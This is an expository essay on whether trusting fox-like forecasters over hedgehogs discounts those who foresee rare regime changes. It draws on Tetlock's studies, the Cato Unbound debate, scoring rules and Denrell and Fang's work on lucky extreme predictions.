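# Hedgehogs, foxes and rare transformative changes: does trusting open-minded forecasters discount the people who turn out right?

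## Foxes, hedgehogs and the case against trusting only foxes

Psychologists who study forecasting sort people by how they reason. A hedgehog explains and predicts most things from one main idea, usually with high confidence. A fox draws on many ideas, looks for counterarguments and states forecasts tentatively. Foxes have the better record on average, so it seems sensible to give them more weight when experts disagree. However, some of the people who foresee sudden, permanent changes in the world are hedgehogs, and giving foxes more weight means discounting those hedgehogs' correct warnings.

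### From a Greek proverb to a psychological scale

The two animals come from the Greek poet Archilochus, who wrote that the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Scholars disagree about what he meant. *The Hedgehog and the Fox*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's 1953 essay on Tolstoy's view of history, grants that the line may mean only that the fox's cunning fails against the hedgehog's single defence. Berlin preferred to read it figuratively, as a way of dividing writers and thinkers. Hedgehogs, such as Dante and Dostoevsky, relate everything to one central vision, while foxes, such as Shakespeare, Pushkin and Joyce, pursue many ends, often unrelated and sometimes contradictory. Berlin argued that Tolstoy was a fox by nature who believed in being a hedgehog. He also warned that the dichotomy, if pressed, becomes "artificial, scholastic and ultimately absurd". He was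 classifying temperaments, so a hedgehog in his sense need not make predictions at all.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock used the distinction to explain why some experts forecast better than others. In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) traced the project to the 1980s, when he watched political advisers on the left and the right explain away their failed predictions about Gorbachev and the Soviet Union. He later collected some 28,000 forecasts from about 280 experts. The better forecasters differed from the worse in their style of reasoning, but not in their ideology, qualifications or access to classified information.

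Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner described the two styles in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), an exchange in the Cato Institute's online magazine. Hedgehogs used one analytical tool in many domains and kept their analysis simple by leaving out "distractions". They said "moreover" more often than "however", and were far more likely to call something certain or impossible. Foxes used many tools and sources, changed direction mid-argument, and were happy to say "maybe". Tetlock used a questionnaire to place people on a scale between the two, and many fell somewhere in the middle. People scored closer to the hedgehog end if they agreed that the most common mistake in decisions is to drop good ideas too quickly, and closer to the fox end if they said they saw how both sides could be right in most conflicts.

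### Three traits in one word

That description combines at least three separate traits: relying on one idea, resisting contrary evidence, and stating extreme probabilities. They may often occur in the same person, but they don't have to.

An economist might explain every recession by the growth of private debt, yet put the chance of a recession next year at 30% and cut it to 10% when households pay off their loans faster than she expected. She relies on a single theory like a hedgehog, but her probabilities and her response to evidence are those of a fox. Conversely, a columnist might draw on history, psychology and polling but stay 95% sure of the same election result from January on, whatever the polls do.

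Real people can also be a mix of the two. In Cato Unbound's *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* (2011), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita described his own method as half fox and half hedgehog. "Acting like a fox", he asks a wide range of experts for facts only: who wants to influence a decision, what outcome each party favours, how much the issue matters to them, how willing they are to compromise, and how much influence they have. He then feeds the answers into a single model from game theory, the mathematics of choices among people who anticipate each other's choices, which produces a spread of probabilities. So he relies heavily on one idea, but without calling outcomes "certain" or "impossible" as Tetlock found hedgehogs did.

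Tetlock measured resistance to evidence separately, by comparing how far experts shifted their beliefs after a surprise with how far they ought to have shifted them, according to *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of his 2005 book of that name. The separation matters for deciding what a listener can learn from hedgehogs. If their errors come mostly from their extreme numbers, and their occasional foresight comes from following one idea further than other people do, a listener could discount the numbers and keep the idea. If the foresight comes from the extreme numbers themselves, because someone who often makes extreme forecasts will sometimes be right, the listener would have much less worth keeping.

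### Contrarian calls, regime changes and conviction

The economist John Cochrane's *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (Cato Unbound, 2011) gives Milton Friedman as an example of a successful hedgehog. In his 1968 presidential address to the American Economic Association, Friedman said that continued inflation would not bring unemployment down and would end in stagflation, meaning high inflation and high unemployment together. He reasoned from one set of principles and ignored the big computer models and statistical correlations of the day. "And he was right", Cochrane wrote. Cochrane was defending hedgehogs and picked one who succeeded, so the example shows that such people exist but not how common they are. It is still useful for defining some terms.

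Friedman's forecast was a *contrarian call*, meaning a forecast that most informed people reject at the time. A contrarian call doesn't have to be extreme. If every other specialist gives an event a 1% chance, someone who gives it a 20% chance is making a contrarian call, even though they think the event probably won't happen.

Friedman foresaw a *regime change*, meaning a lasting break after which past frequencies and trends no longer predict well. Economists had read the earlier data as showing a dependable trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but it stopped holding in the 1970s. A change of government need not be a regime change in this sense. Bueno de Mesquita reports that in May 2010 he told an investment group that Hosni Mubarak's government in Egypt faced replacement within the coming year, and Mubarak fell in February 2011. Yet by 2014 Egypt again had a president from the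 army, so a forecaster who had simply extrapolated from the previous sixty years would not have been wrong for long. A disaster need not be a regime change either, since a great earthquake can surprise everyone without changing the long-run frequency of earthquakes.

*Conviction* means holding to an idea despite disagreement. It covers both confidence, which is thinking the idea is very likely true, and commitment, which is deciding to keep working on it. An oil prospector who drills at a site with a one-in-ten chance of oil has commitment without confidence, and may be rational if a successful well would pay for twenty dry ones. Outsiders see only the drilling and easily mistake the prospector's commitment for confidence.

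Finally, a *trust rule* is a policy for deciding how much weight to give each adviser. Everyone has one, even if it is as simple as "believe the professor". The rule at issue here gives more weight to fox-like thinkers. Say a fox puts the chance of some upheaval at 5% and a hedgehog puts it at 60%. A listener who weights them equally arrives at 32.5%, while one who gives the fox four times the hedgehog's weight arrives at 16%.

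### Scoring a forecast

Saying that foxes are "more accurate" requires a measure of accuracy. One measure is *calibration*, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the things a calibrated forecaster puts at 10%, about one in ten occurs. Gardner and Tetlock, in Cato Unbound, put weather forecasters and professional bridge players among the best-calibrated groups that researchers have studied. But calibration alone is a modest achievement, because a person who knows nothing else can get it by always quoting the *base rate*, which is how often events of a given kind happen.

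Two scores are stricter measures of accuracy. The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over forecasts. Lower is better. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, also averaged over forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores zero and everyone else scores below zero, so closer to zero is better.

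Imagine ten countries, and suppose that in one of them the government falls within the year. Three people had given forecasts for all ten.

| Forecasts | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for every country | 0.090 | −0.33 |
| 1% for every country | 0.098 | −0.47 |
| 90% for three countries, one of them the right one, and 5% for the other seven | 0.165 | −0.51 |

For the top row, nine squared gaps of 0.1 and one of 0.9 add up to 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90, which divided by ten gives 0.09. The forecaster in the bottom row had one *hit* (a warning followed by the event) and two *false alarms* (warnings without the event). The other two gave no warnings, so each had one *miss* (an event without a warning). The forecaster in the bottom row comes last on both scores but was the only one to warn the country where the event happened.

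The two scores penalize near-certain errors very differently. If the person in the middle row had said 0% instead of 1%, their Brier score would barely have changed, from 0.098 to 0.100. Their logarithmic score would have gone to minus infinity, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens keeps that score however accurate their other forecasts are.

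Both scores reward honest forecasts. If someone believes that an event has probability *p* and announces *q*, their expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The expected logarithmic score is highest at *q* = *p*. In their standard forms, however, neither score is weighted by the stakes, so missing a revolution carries the same penalty as missing a by-election.

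### Why anyone would go by style

Most listeners need other ways to decide whom to trust because they can't judge the experts' arguments themselves. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) described a novice facing two experts who contradict each other. Much of what each expert says is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice can't tell whether it is true or how well the evidence supports the conclusion. Goldman listed five things the novice could use instead of trusting an expert blindly: the arguments as the experts present them, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

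Most of that list is little help in judging a contrarian forecast about a regime change. Such a forecast lacks agreement from other experts by definition. Goldman himself doubted that counting heads always helps, since a guru's thousand slavish followers add nothing to the guru's word. Gardner and Tetlock, in Cato Unbound, judged the predictive value that doctorates and Nobel Prizes add to be "disconcertingly close to zero". Both sides usually have interests and biases. And forecasters can hardly have a track record of predicting a kind of change that happens only once.

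Goldman thought a novice could still learn something from how experts argue, even without following the content. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never manages to respond, the novice may reasonably infer that the first expert knows more. Goldman called this indirect justification, and he was wary of it because a quick and polished speaker can look well informed without being so.

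Thinking style resembles Goldman's indirect signs, but it has one advantage over them. A layperson can hear whether an adviser says "however" or "moreover", and Tetlock's data connect that habit to scored accuracy. The listener can therefore judge an adviser who has no track record by the record of people who reason similarly. This inference is only as good as the resemblance between the questions Tetlock scored and the question at hand, and in a regime change the past is by definition a poor guide.

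### The argument, premise by premise

The case against the fox-favouring trust rule goes as follows.

1. Foxes are more accurate on average.
2. Hedgehogs are over-represented among those who foresee regime changes.
3. A rule that weights people by style therefore gives too little weight to those who foresee regime changes.
4. Regime changes matter enough for the misses to outweigh the false alarms avoided.

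Conclusion: people who use the rule should change it.

Tetlock's own side of the debate has made claims close to premises 2 and 4. In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), a reply to Cochrane in Cato Unbound, Gardner and Tetlock offered what they considered a more plausible defence of hedgehogs than his. They wrote that hedgehogs are bold forecasters who account for a disproportionate share of the spectacular successes, and that when something really surprising happens, there is usually a hedgehog who can claim credit. In an earlier talk, Tetlock had given the civil war in Yugoslavia, Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait and the collapse of the internet bubble as examples. He also listed far-out hedgehog predictions that failed, including a global depression and a Dow Jones index at 36,000. Gardner and Tetlock wrote that the hits come with a high rate of false alarms, and that whether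 they are worth it is a value judgement. They did not recommend trusting hedgehogs more.

Premise 1 is a concession. A defender of the argument can accept all of Tetlock's averages, because the objection is to what averages leave out.

Premise 2 is about what share of the people who foresaw a change were hedgehogs. If half of all experts are hedgehogs and eight of the ten who foresaw some upheaval were hedgehogs, the premise is true of that upheaval. The premise does not cover how many other hedgehogs predicted upheavals that never came. A listener needs that number to work out the likelihood ratio of a hedgehog's warning, which is how many times more probable the warning is if the change is coming than if it is not.

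Premise 3 depends on the words "too little". The rule gives hedgehogs *less* weight by construction, as it did when the listener moved from 32.5% to 16%. That reduction was excessive only if some higher figure would have been closer to the right answer than 16%, and the observation that hedgehogs sometimes see things first isn't enough to show this.

Premise 4 is partly about values and partly arithmetic. Changing the rule is worthwhile if the extra hits prevent more harm than the extra false alarms cause. If a miss does fifty times as much harm as a false alarm, the change is worthwhile as long as it adds fewer than fifty false alarms for each extra hit. Both the number of false alarms and the relative harm of a miss have to be estimated, and people with different values will disagree about the relative harm.

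The conclusion doesn't specify the new rule. A listener could give every hedgehog more weight on every question, or only on questions where a regime change is a realistic possibility. Or the listener could keep the same probabilities but act on them differently. This is close to Cochrane's own advice in Cato Unbound, which is to name the bad events that could happen and buy insurance against each based on both how painful it would be and how probable it is.

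## What the scored records say about hedgehogs

Most of the evidence on hedgehogs' accuracy comes from one project, which Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His critics and defenders mostly argue over the same data, so how he collected them matters.

### How Tetlock ran the study

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or giving advice on political and economic trends. They typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years in their field. He promised them anonymity and, for almost two decades, asked them for forecasts on subjects inside and outside their specialities, mostly looking one, three or five years ahead.

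The basic question had three possible outcomes. Jason Collins gives two examples in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. One was whether a government would lose ground, keep its position or strengthen it at the next election, and the other was whether GDP growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10, so a rating of 7 meant 70%.

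This format probably explains why accounts of the book disagree about how many forecasts it covers. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, count 82,361, while Tetlock spoke of 28,000. If the larger figure is the number of probabilities given and the smaller one is the number of questions answered, the larger should be three times the smaller, and a third of 82,361 is about 27,450.

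Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and on discrimination, which is how well a forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't. Someone who gives every outcome the same probability has no discrimination. He then checked whether accuracy was related to the forecasters' backgrounds, the content of their beliefs or their style of reasoning, which he measured with the fox–hedgehog questionnaire. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, reasoning style had the strongest correlation with accuracy, significant at the 1% level, and more famous forecasters were slightly less accurate.

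A pattern found by searching through many candidates deserves less trust than one predicted in advance, because the more candidates a researcher tries, the more likely one is to pass the test by luck. This pattern also held within separate parts of the data. Foxes beat hedgehogs on short-term and long-term questions, among specialists and among people forecasting outside their field, and on both calibration and discrimination.

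### The scores

Overcoming Bias lists the results on a single accuracy scale, where higher is better and the average expert scores zero. "Chimp" is Tetlock's name for random guessing, which here means giving the three outcomes equal chances.

| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Base rates from the recent past, broad version | −0.045 |
| Base rates from the recent past, narrow version | −0.025 |
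| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Chimp | −0.010 |
| Average expert | 0.000 |
| Base rates of the forecast period itself | 0.000 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Extrapolation of each case's own trend, aggressive | 0.025 |
| Extrapolation of each case's own trend, cautious | 0.035 |
| Autoregressive distributed lag models | 0.070 |

The models in the last row predict a quantity statistically from its own past values and those of related quantities. They explained 47% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best foxes and less than 7% for the worst hedgehogs. Foxes were further behind these models (0.055) than ahead of hedgehogs (0.040). So premise 1, that foxes are more accurate on average, is true, but foxes were only modestly good forecasters.

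Hedgehogs scored worse than foxes in a period when predictions of change had plenty of opportunity to come true. This weakens the objection that foxes may have won because little was changing, which would have favored cautious forecasts. The study ran through the collapse of the Soviet Union, and the base-rate rows also suggest that a good deal was changing. If events had kept happening about as often as before, base rates from the recent past should have scored about as well as those from the forecast period, but they scored worse than the chimp.

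Hedgehogs did worst in the situation that matters most here, making long-range forecasts in their own field. Foxes forecast better inside their field than outside it, but hedgehogs forecast worse. Hedgehogs with extreme political views also did far worse than the moderates. A lone specialist who applies one theory to the distant future of his own subject, and reaches a conclusion his colleagues find extreme, matches the study's worst-scoring kind of forecaster on every count. But these scores are averages over many such people, and one of them could still have been right.

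### Too much change

All groups of experts overestimated the probability of change. Hedgehogs did so more than foxes, and the summary *Expert Political Judgment* attributes their poorer accuracy to this. Some hedgehogs were extreme optimists who expected rapid improvement, and others were extreme pessimists who expected collapse.

These errors pointed in opposite directions, so averaging largely cancelled them out. Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. The hedgehog average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the fox average beat only about 70% of individual foxes. Relying on a single hedgehog was therefore much riskier than relying on a single fox.

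Expecting too much change also makes a hedgehog's success hard to interpret. Someone who regularly overestimates the chance of upheaval will have given a high probability to whichever upheaval eventually comes, whether or not they had any insight into that case.

### Too little correction

A hedgehog who expected too much change could in principle learn from the mistake. To test whether hedgehogs did, Tetlock used Bayes' theorem, the probability rule for updating beliefs on evidence, as his standard.

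Suppose an analyst is 80% sure of her theory. A coup has a 20% chance under her theory and a 60% chance under the rival theory, and the coup happens. Her confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 57%, a drop of 23 percentage points. After failures like this, Tetlock's foxes made 59% of the prescribed change and his hedgehogs made 19%. The analyst would end up at about 67% if she updated like the average fox and about 76% if she updated like the average hedgehog. Some hedgehogs became surer of their theory after it failed.

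When events went their way, the hedgehogs moved 80% of the prescribed distance and the foxes 60%. If the analyst's failure is followed by a success of equal weight, an event to which her theory gave 60% and the rival 20%, the two pieces of evidence cancel and she should be back at 80%. She finishes at about 78% with the foxes' rates of updating and at about 87% with the hedgehogs' rates. A long run of mixed results would therefore make a hedgehog more and more certain, which is a reason to discount his stated confidence even when he has been testing his theory against events for decades.

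Experts also avoided counting a failed prediction as a failure by saying that an outside shock had intervened, that the prediction had almost come true, or that it would come true later. Hedgehogs used these defences more than foxes did. The last defence is especially convenient for people who predict a great transformation without giving a date, because waiting can never prove them wrong.

### The defences Tetlock tested

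In a chapter of his book called "The Hedgehogs Strike Back", Tetlock considered whether his scoring was unfair. He tried changing the scores in the ways a defender of hedgehogs might ask for.

One change to the scoring gave extra credit for boldness, since perhaps a forecaster who says "certain" and is right deserves more than the standard score allows. Hedgehogs used probabilities of 0% and 100% more often than foxes, but they were wrong so often when they did that no reasonable bonus for the successes made up for the failures.

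Many experts said they had made "the right mistake", since it is better to prepare for a war that never comes than to be unprepared for one that does. Tetlock also adjusted the scores to excuse such errors, but hedgehogs still scored worse than foxes. One likely reason is that hedgehogs exaggerated both dangers and good prospects, and the adjustment covered only the exaggerated dangers.

This test comes closest to premise 4, that the misses outweigh the false alarms avoided. The earlier example of ten countries, one of whose governments falls, shows what such a correction can do. The forecaster who put 90% on three countries, including the right one, had a worse Brier score than the one who said 10% for all ten. Her score becomes better than his if the error on the fallen government counts about twice as heavily as the other errors. A forecaster who put 90% on all ten countries would need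 that error to count nine times as heavily. Since no sensible correction made up for the worse scores of Tetlock's hedgehogs, they were probably more like the forecaster who put 90% on all ten.

Some disasters are hundreds of times worse than a false alarm, so a defender could argue for a much heavier weight. With any weight above nine, however, the person who warned all ten countries beats the person who quoted the base rate, even though neither distinguished between the countries. A weight that high may justify buying insurance, but it no longer helps identify who has foresight.

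The scores of both foxes and hedgehogs rose when adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, so hedgehogs didn't catch up. Adjusting for disputes over what had happened made no difference to the gap, because the two groups raised such disputes about equally often.

Giving credit for near misses narrowed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes. If a province votes narrowly against independence, it seems harsh to treat a forecast of secession as a complete failure. Hedgehogs gained more from this credit because more of their forecasts had failed. But only implausibly generous credit erased the foxes' lead, and the experts asking for it rarely offered the same to rivals whose predictions had almost come true.

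Some hedgehogs argued that a few years was too short a test, because the deep trends would prevail even if particular events were unpredictable. But as Collins points out, the hedgehogs disagreed about what the deep trends were, so at most a few could be right. This answers the claim that hedgehogs *as a group* see further ahead. One of them may still have done so, but Collins's point gives the listener no way to tell which.

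### Where foxes did worse

Foxes had their own weakness. Planners often ask experts to work through scenarios, detailed stories about how the future might unfold, hoping to make them more open-minded. Tetlock tried this by asking experts whether Canada would break up, around the time of Quebec's referendum on independence. He split the question into branches with different election results, referendum outcomes, economic conditions and levels of bitterness, and the experts gave each branch a probability.

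The probabilities added up to 1, as they should, for the simple question, but for the branches they added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes. Each story seemed plausible once described, and foxes were more willing than hedgehogs to take a new one seriously. The effect was strongest for stories about change. When the experts then had to bring their totals back to 1, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes stayed partly influenced by the stories, and the foxes' accuracy fell to about the hedgehogs' level.

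So foxes aren't always too cautious about upheaval. Left to themselves, they leaned towards modest change or none, but a set of vivid scenarios made them expect too much change. The hedgehogs' stubbornness protected them from this error. The experiment also weakens the case for asking foxes to imagine more regime changes so that they miss fewer.

### Cochrane's defence and the replies

In the 2011 exchange in Cato Unbound, Cochrane argued that Tetlock had tested the wrong skill. An *unconditional* forecast says what will happen, and past correlations are often enough to make one. A *conditional* forecast says what will happen if somebody takes an action, such as raising a tax, which requires an understanding of causes. Cochrane wrote that the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates is a good signal of a coming recession, but that a government could not necessarily prevent the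 recession by changing the gap. He thought hedgehogs were bad at unconditional forecasts, like everyone else, but good at conditional ones, because a few firm principles keep them from getting lost in detail. His examples were Friedman and Ronald Reagan.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* that researchers can score conditional forecasts too, by collecting many of them and scoring only those whose conditions are met. This takes more forecasts, since most can't be scored. Hanson found it "a bit suspicious" that neither Cochrane nor Bueno de Mesquita had offered to take part in such a test. Bueno de Mesquita objected that he had done so. His game-theory model had won a 2003 competition in which a US defence agency compared about six quantitative methods for predicting al-Qaeda's tactics and targets. Hanson answered that the other entries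 were probably hedgehog methods as well, so the result couldn't show that hedgehogs beat foxes.

Gardner and Tetlock doubted Cochrane's hypothesis but wanted someone to test it. They expected the test to be difficult in practice, because a forecaster whose prediction fails can nearly always say that the government didn't carry out the policy exactly as he meant. They also noted that experts become less accurate as they judge more complicated combinations of events, and a conditional forecast involves at least two events. This is a reason to doubt Cochrane's claim, but the study didn't test it directly. His defence could still be right, but so far it rests on examples he chose knowing how they had turned out.

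### The spectacular hits

The best support for premise 2, that hedgehogs are over-represented among those who foresee regime changes, is Gardner and Tetlock's concession about spectacular hits. It carries some weight because Tetlock had the data and no wish to flatter hedgehogs. The examples come from a Tetlock talk:

| Hits | Failures |
|---|---|
| Civil war in Yugoslavia | A global depression |
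| Iraq's invasion of Kuwait | Nuclear attack by developing nations |
| Collapse of the internet bubble | Dow Jones index at 36,000 |

The list happens to have three on each side, but the same talk described the failures as "a great many". Neither the talk nor the Cato exchange gave the number of failures, or how many hedgehogs and foxes had expected each event. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio of a hedgehog's warning.

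The hits were also not all regime changes. The break-up of Yugoslavia was one, since the country never came back, but Iraq's occupation of Kuwait lasted only seven months. The fall in internet shares arguably ended a break with the past, because prices moved back towards their old relation to profits, and a forecaster who knew earlier bubbles well might have expected that. All three events surprised people, so they support a weaker version of premise 2, that hedgehogs are over-represented among people who foresee surprises.

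Even that may partly reflect which experts the public hears from. Hedgehogs make better television guests, and Tetlock found that more prominent experts were more overconfident. People are therefore more likely to remember a famous hedgehog's correct forecast than an obscure fox's forecast that gave the same event a 40% chance.

Tschoegl and Armstrong defend hedgehogs on grounds that don't depend on their being right. As an economist for a Swiss bank in Tokyo, Tschoegl noticed that his clients, who were fund managers, listened to several forecasters to learn the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. A hedgehog helped them by arguing sincerely for a view outside the consensus, and became just another fox if he moved towards the middle. On this account, hedgehogs can be "usefully wrong" most of the time, provided that the listener treats their forecasts as possibilities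 to plan for and doesn't adopt their probabilities.

### Whether the questions were fair

The economist Bryan Caplan admired the book but thought it undersold experts. In Bet On It's *Tackling Tetlock*, he pointed out that Tetlock had deliberately left out questions that specialists would find "dumb", which are the ones they agree on and usually get right. He added in Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* that the questions were also too easy for the chimp, meaning a random guesser. The answer options covered only sensible ranges, so the chimp could never predict that GDP would grow by a million per cent. When Tetlock gave the task to psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, they did much worse than the chimp.

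Caplan's objection is a good argument against the popular conclusion that experts know nothing. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues later rejected that conclusion too, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), and complained that reviewers had exaggerated how badly the experts did. But the objection does little to defend hedgehogs, who faced the same kinds of question as the foxes. Easier questions would probably have raised both groups' scores and perhaps narrowed the gap, since even dogmatic economists know what is common knowledge in their field.

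The ready-made answers also make it hard to identify who predicted a regime change. If the options are that a ruling party gains, holds or loses ground, someone who expects it to lose a few seats and someone who expects the state to dissolve give the same answer. Forecasters also can't get credit for thinking of a possibility nobody else had considered, because the researcher has to think of it first to include it in the questionnaire. If hedgehogs are good at thinking of such possibilities, Tetlock's scores would mostly miss that skill.

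Bueno de Mesquita made a related complaint in *Judging Judgment* (2010), his contribution to a symposium on the book. He argued that Tetlock had chosen people for how many facts they knew about a place, and that forecasters who work from a general theory had barely had a chance to compete. He also warned that statistical methods do badly at "fundamental breaks from the past", when the old relations between variables stop holding. That warning applies to the models at the bottom of the score table, which beat everyone on average but rely on those relations. It is a reason not to expect too much of the models in a regime change, but it doesn't show that hedgehogs would do better.

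### What later forecasts add

After US intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, their research arm began looking for better methods and in 2011 set up a forecasting tournament between five teams, as Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) recounts. Tetlock's team planned to measure the thinking styles of 2,400 volunteers, so the tournament could show whether the old pattern would appear among new people.

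Edge's *A Short Course in Superforecasting* reports that looking at a narrow question from many angles and quickly readjusting the probabilities helped, while a grand theory about, for example, the nature of modern China did not. These habits are close to what psychologists call actively open-minded thinking, which means seeking out and weighing evidence against one's own view. The result strengthens premise 1, at least for narrow questions with a clear answer in the near future. Grand theories have the least to offer on such questions, so the tournament was a weaker test of hedgehogs' supposed strength.

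Tetlock's old files held a few longer-range forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 25 years. When Tetlock and colleagues scored them, specialists on nuclear weapons beat other forecasters at predicting which countries would openly acquire the bomb, but specialists on borders and secession did not beat other forecasters in their own field. The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers had no fox–hedgehog scores for this analysis. Still, the results qualify the finding that experts expect too much change. Experts overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but their forecasts on borders were on average too low. Of the 40 possible changes Tetlock had asked about, nine happened within 25 years.

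The same paper shows how much a forecaster's reputation can depend on a single event. In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, while the others said 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007. The specialists' Brier score became 0.85 and the others' 0.73, so the specialists now scored worse. The researchers called it "a logical truth" that whenever the best forecasters think a disaster less likely than everyone else does, they will look worse if it happens. To discourage forecasters from dismissing such risks, they recommended replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score.

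## Why one correct extreme call can point to poor judgement

Premise 2, that hedgehogs are over-represented among those who foresee regime changes, could be true even if hedgehogs had no special foresight. Extreme events are rare and the evidence for them is usually weak beforehand, so careful people seldom predict them. When one happens, most of those who predicted it will be people who make extreme predictions on weak evidence. Denrell and Fang derived this result from a formal model of forecasting in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), then looked for the pattern in two laboratory experiments and a newspaper's survey of economists.

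### Overreacting to weak evidence

The argument holds even if everyone has equally good information, as long as some people treat weak evidence as stronger than it is.

Suppose a publisher receives 1,000 manuscripts, ten of which will become bestsellers. Test readers love eight of those ten and 198 of the other 990. Their enthusiasm therefore raises the chance of a bestseller from 1% to about 4% (8 out of 206). A careful editor knows this and never predicts a bestseller, while an excitable editor predicts one whenever test readers love a manuscript.

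| | Careful editor | Excitable editor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forecasts, out of 1,000 | 990 | 800 |
| Bestsellers predicted, out of 10 | 0 | 8 |
| False alarms | 0 | 198 |

Someone who looks back only at the ten bestsellers will think the excitable editor has a gift. Across all the forecasts, a correct one is slightly more likely to have come from the careful editor, but the excitable editor made every correct prediction of a bestseller. Denrell and Fang's experiments and survey showed the same pattern. Among all predictions, an accurate one was a sign of a good forecaster, but among extreme predictions it was a sign of a poor one. Their introduction, quoted in the blogger Cameron's *DoubleQuoting Andreessen with Turing*, describes the person who gets an extreme event right as probably "someone who raves about any new idea or product".

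The example exaggerates the contrast by forcing both editors to answer yes or no. If the publisher had asked for probabilities, the careful editor would have said 4% for the manuscripts that test readers loved and about 0.25% for the rest, which would have given the publisher all the information in the evidence.

People seem to often overreact to weak evidence. In the experiments reported in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), people changed their beliefs too much when the evidence justified raising a 50% belief to less than 60%. They treated the weakest evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was, but reacted too little to strong evidence.

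Fang has given two explanations of who makes bold calls. In *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, an article from her business school, NYU Stern, she says that they come from people who overreact to signals. She also told *The New Yorker*, in a passage that NYU Stern reproduces, that bold predictors overestimate how likely extreme events are in general. These errors differ because someone who overreacts changes his forecast with every piece of news, while someone who overestimates extreme events may ignore the news entirely. Tetlock's hedgehogs are closer to the second type, since they expected too much change and barely changed their views when events went against them. Either error would put a person among the few who called a rare event correctly.

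### The experiments and the newspaper survey

Denrell (2013) says in a *Harvard Business Review* interview, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, that the laboratory participants who made wild but successful bets were on average the worst predictors. Other people still remembered them for their successes.

The survey data came from the *Wall Street Journal*, which regularly asks a panel of economists to predict interest rates, inflation and similar quantities. According to a critical post on the investing blog Daily Speculations, Denrell and Fang used forecasts from mid-2002 to mid-2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the panel's average forecast. They calculated how often each economist's forecast was also more than 20% away from the average on those occasions. The correlation between this hit rate and the economist's average error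 on all forecasts was 0.53, so those who predicted more of the extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall. The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst record on the panel. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

Denrell's example of a lucky hit is Sung Won Sohn, who came closest to the actual figures in the last period of the data after ranking 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two. He was one of the few to predict high inflation, and he credited that forecast to a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans.

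The Daily Speculations critic objected that the correlation was bound to appear, because anyone who often departs from the average will catch more surprises and also make larger errors. That is true of someone who departs at random. But economists who departed only when a surprise was coming would have had many hits and small errors, and enough of them would have removed or reversed the correlation. The result is therefore evidence that this panel had few such economists.

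The critic's other complaint, that three years of data is very little, is more serious. The surprises were also small. If the panel's average forecast for inflation was 2%, an outcome of 2.5% counted as extreme. Nothing in the period resembled the end of the Soviet Union, so the survey supports Denrell and Fang's argument for ordinary surprises but doesn't test it for regime changes.

It is also unclear whether the bold economists had poor judgement or just wanted attention. Denrell said he chose this survey because its forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic. But Mitchell and Pearce examined interest-rate and exchange-rate forecasts from the same panel and found signs that independent forecasters made more radical predictions than those who worked for financial institutions. A forecaster with his own business may gain more when a bold prediction makes him famous than he loses when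 one fails and is forgotten. LeCompte's *Why Gurus Go to Extremes* summarises a 2007 model by Lichtendahl and Winkler in which forecasters competing to beat each other do best by stating more extreme probabilities than they believe. A listener should discount the published number in either case, but a forecaster who exaggerated for attention might give a much better answer in private.

### The forecaster's dilemma

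The way of judging that makes flawed forecasters look good in Denrell and Fang's result also makes a flawless forecaster look bad, as Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) showed in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. They observed that the public usually evaluates forecasts only after a disaster. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, for example, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015. Forecasters who expect to be judged this way must choose between giving their honest estimate and exaggerating the danger.

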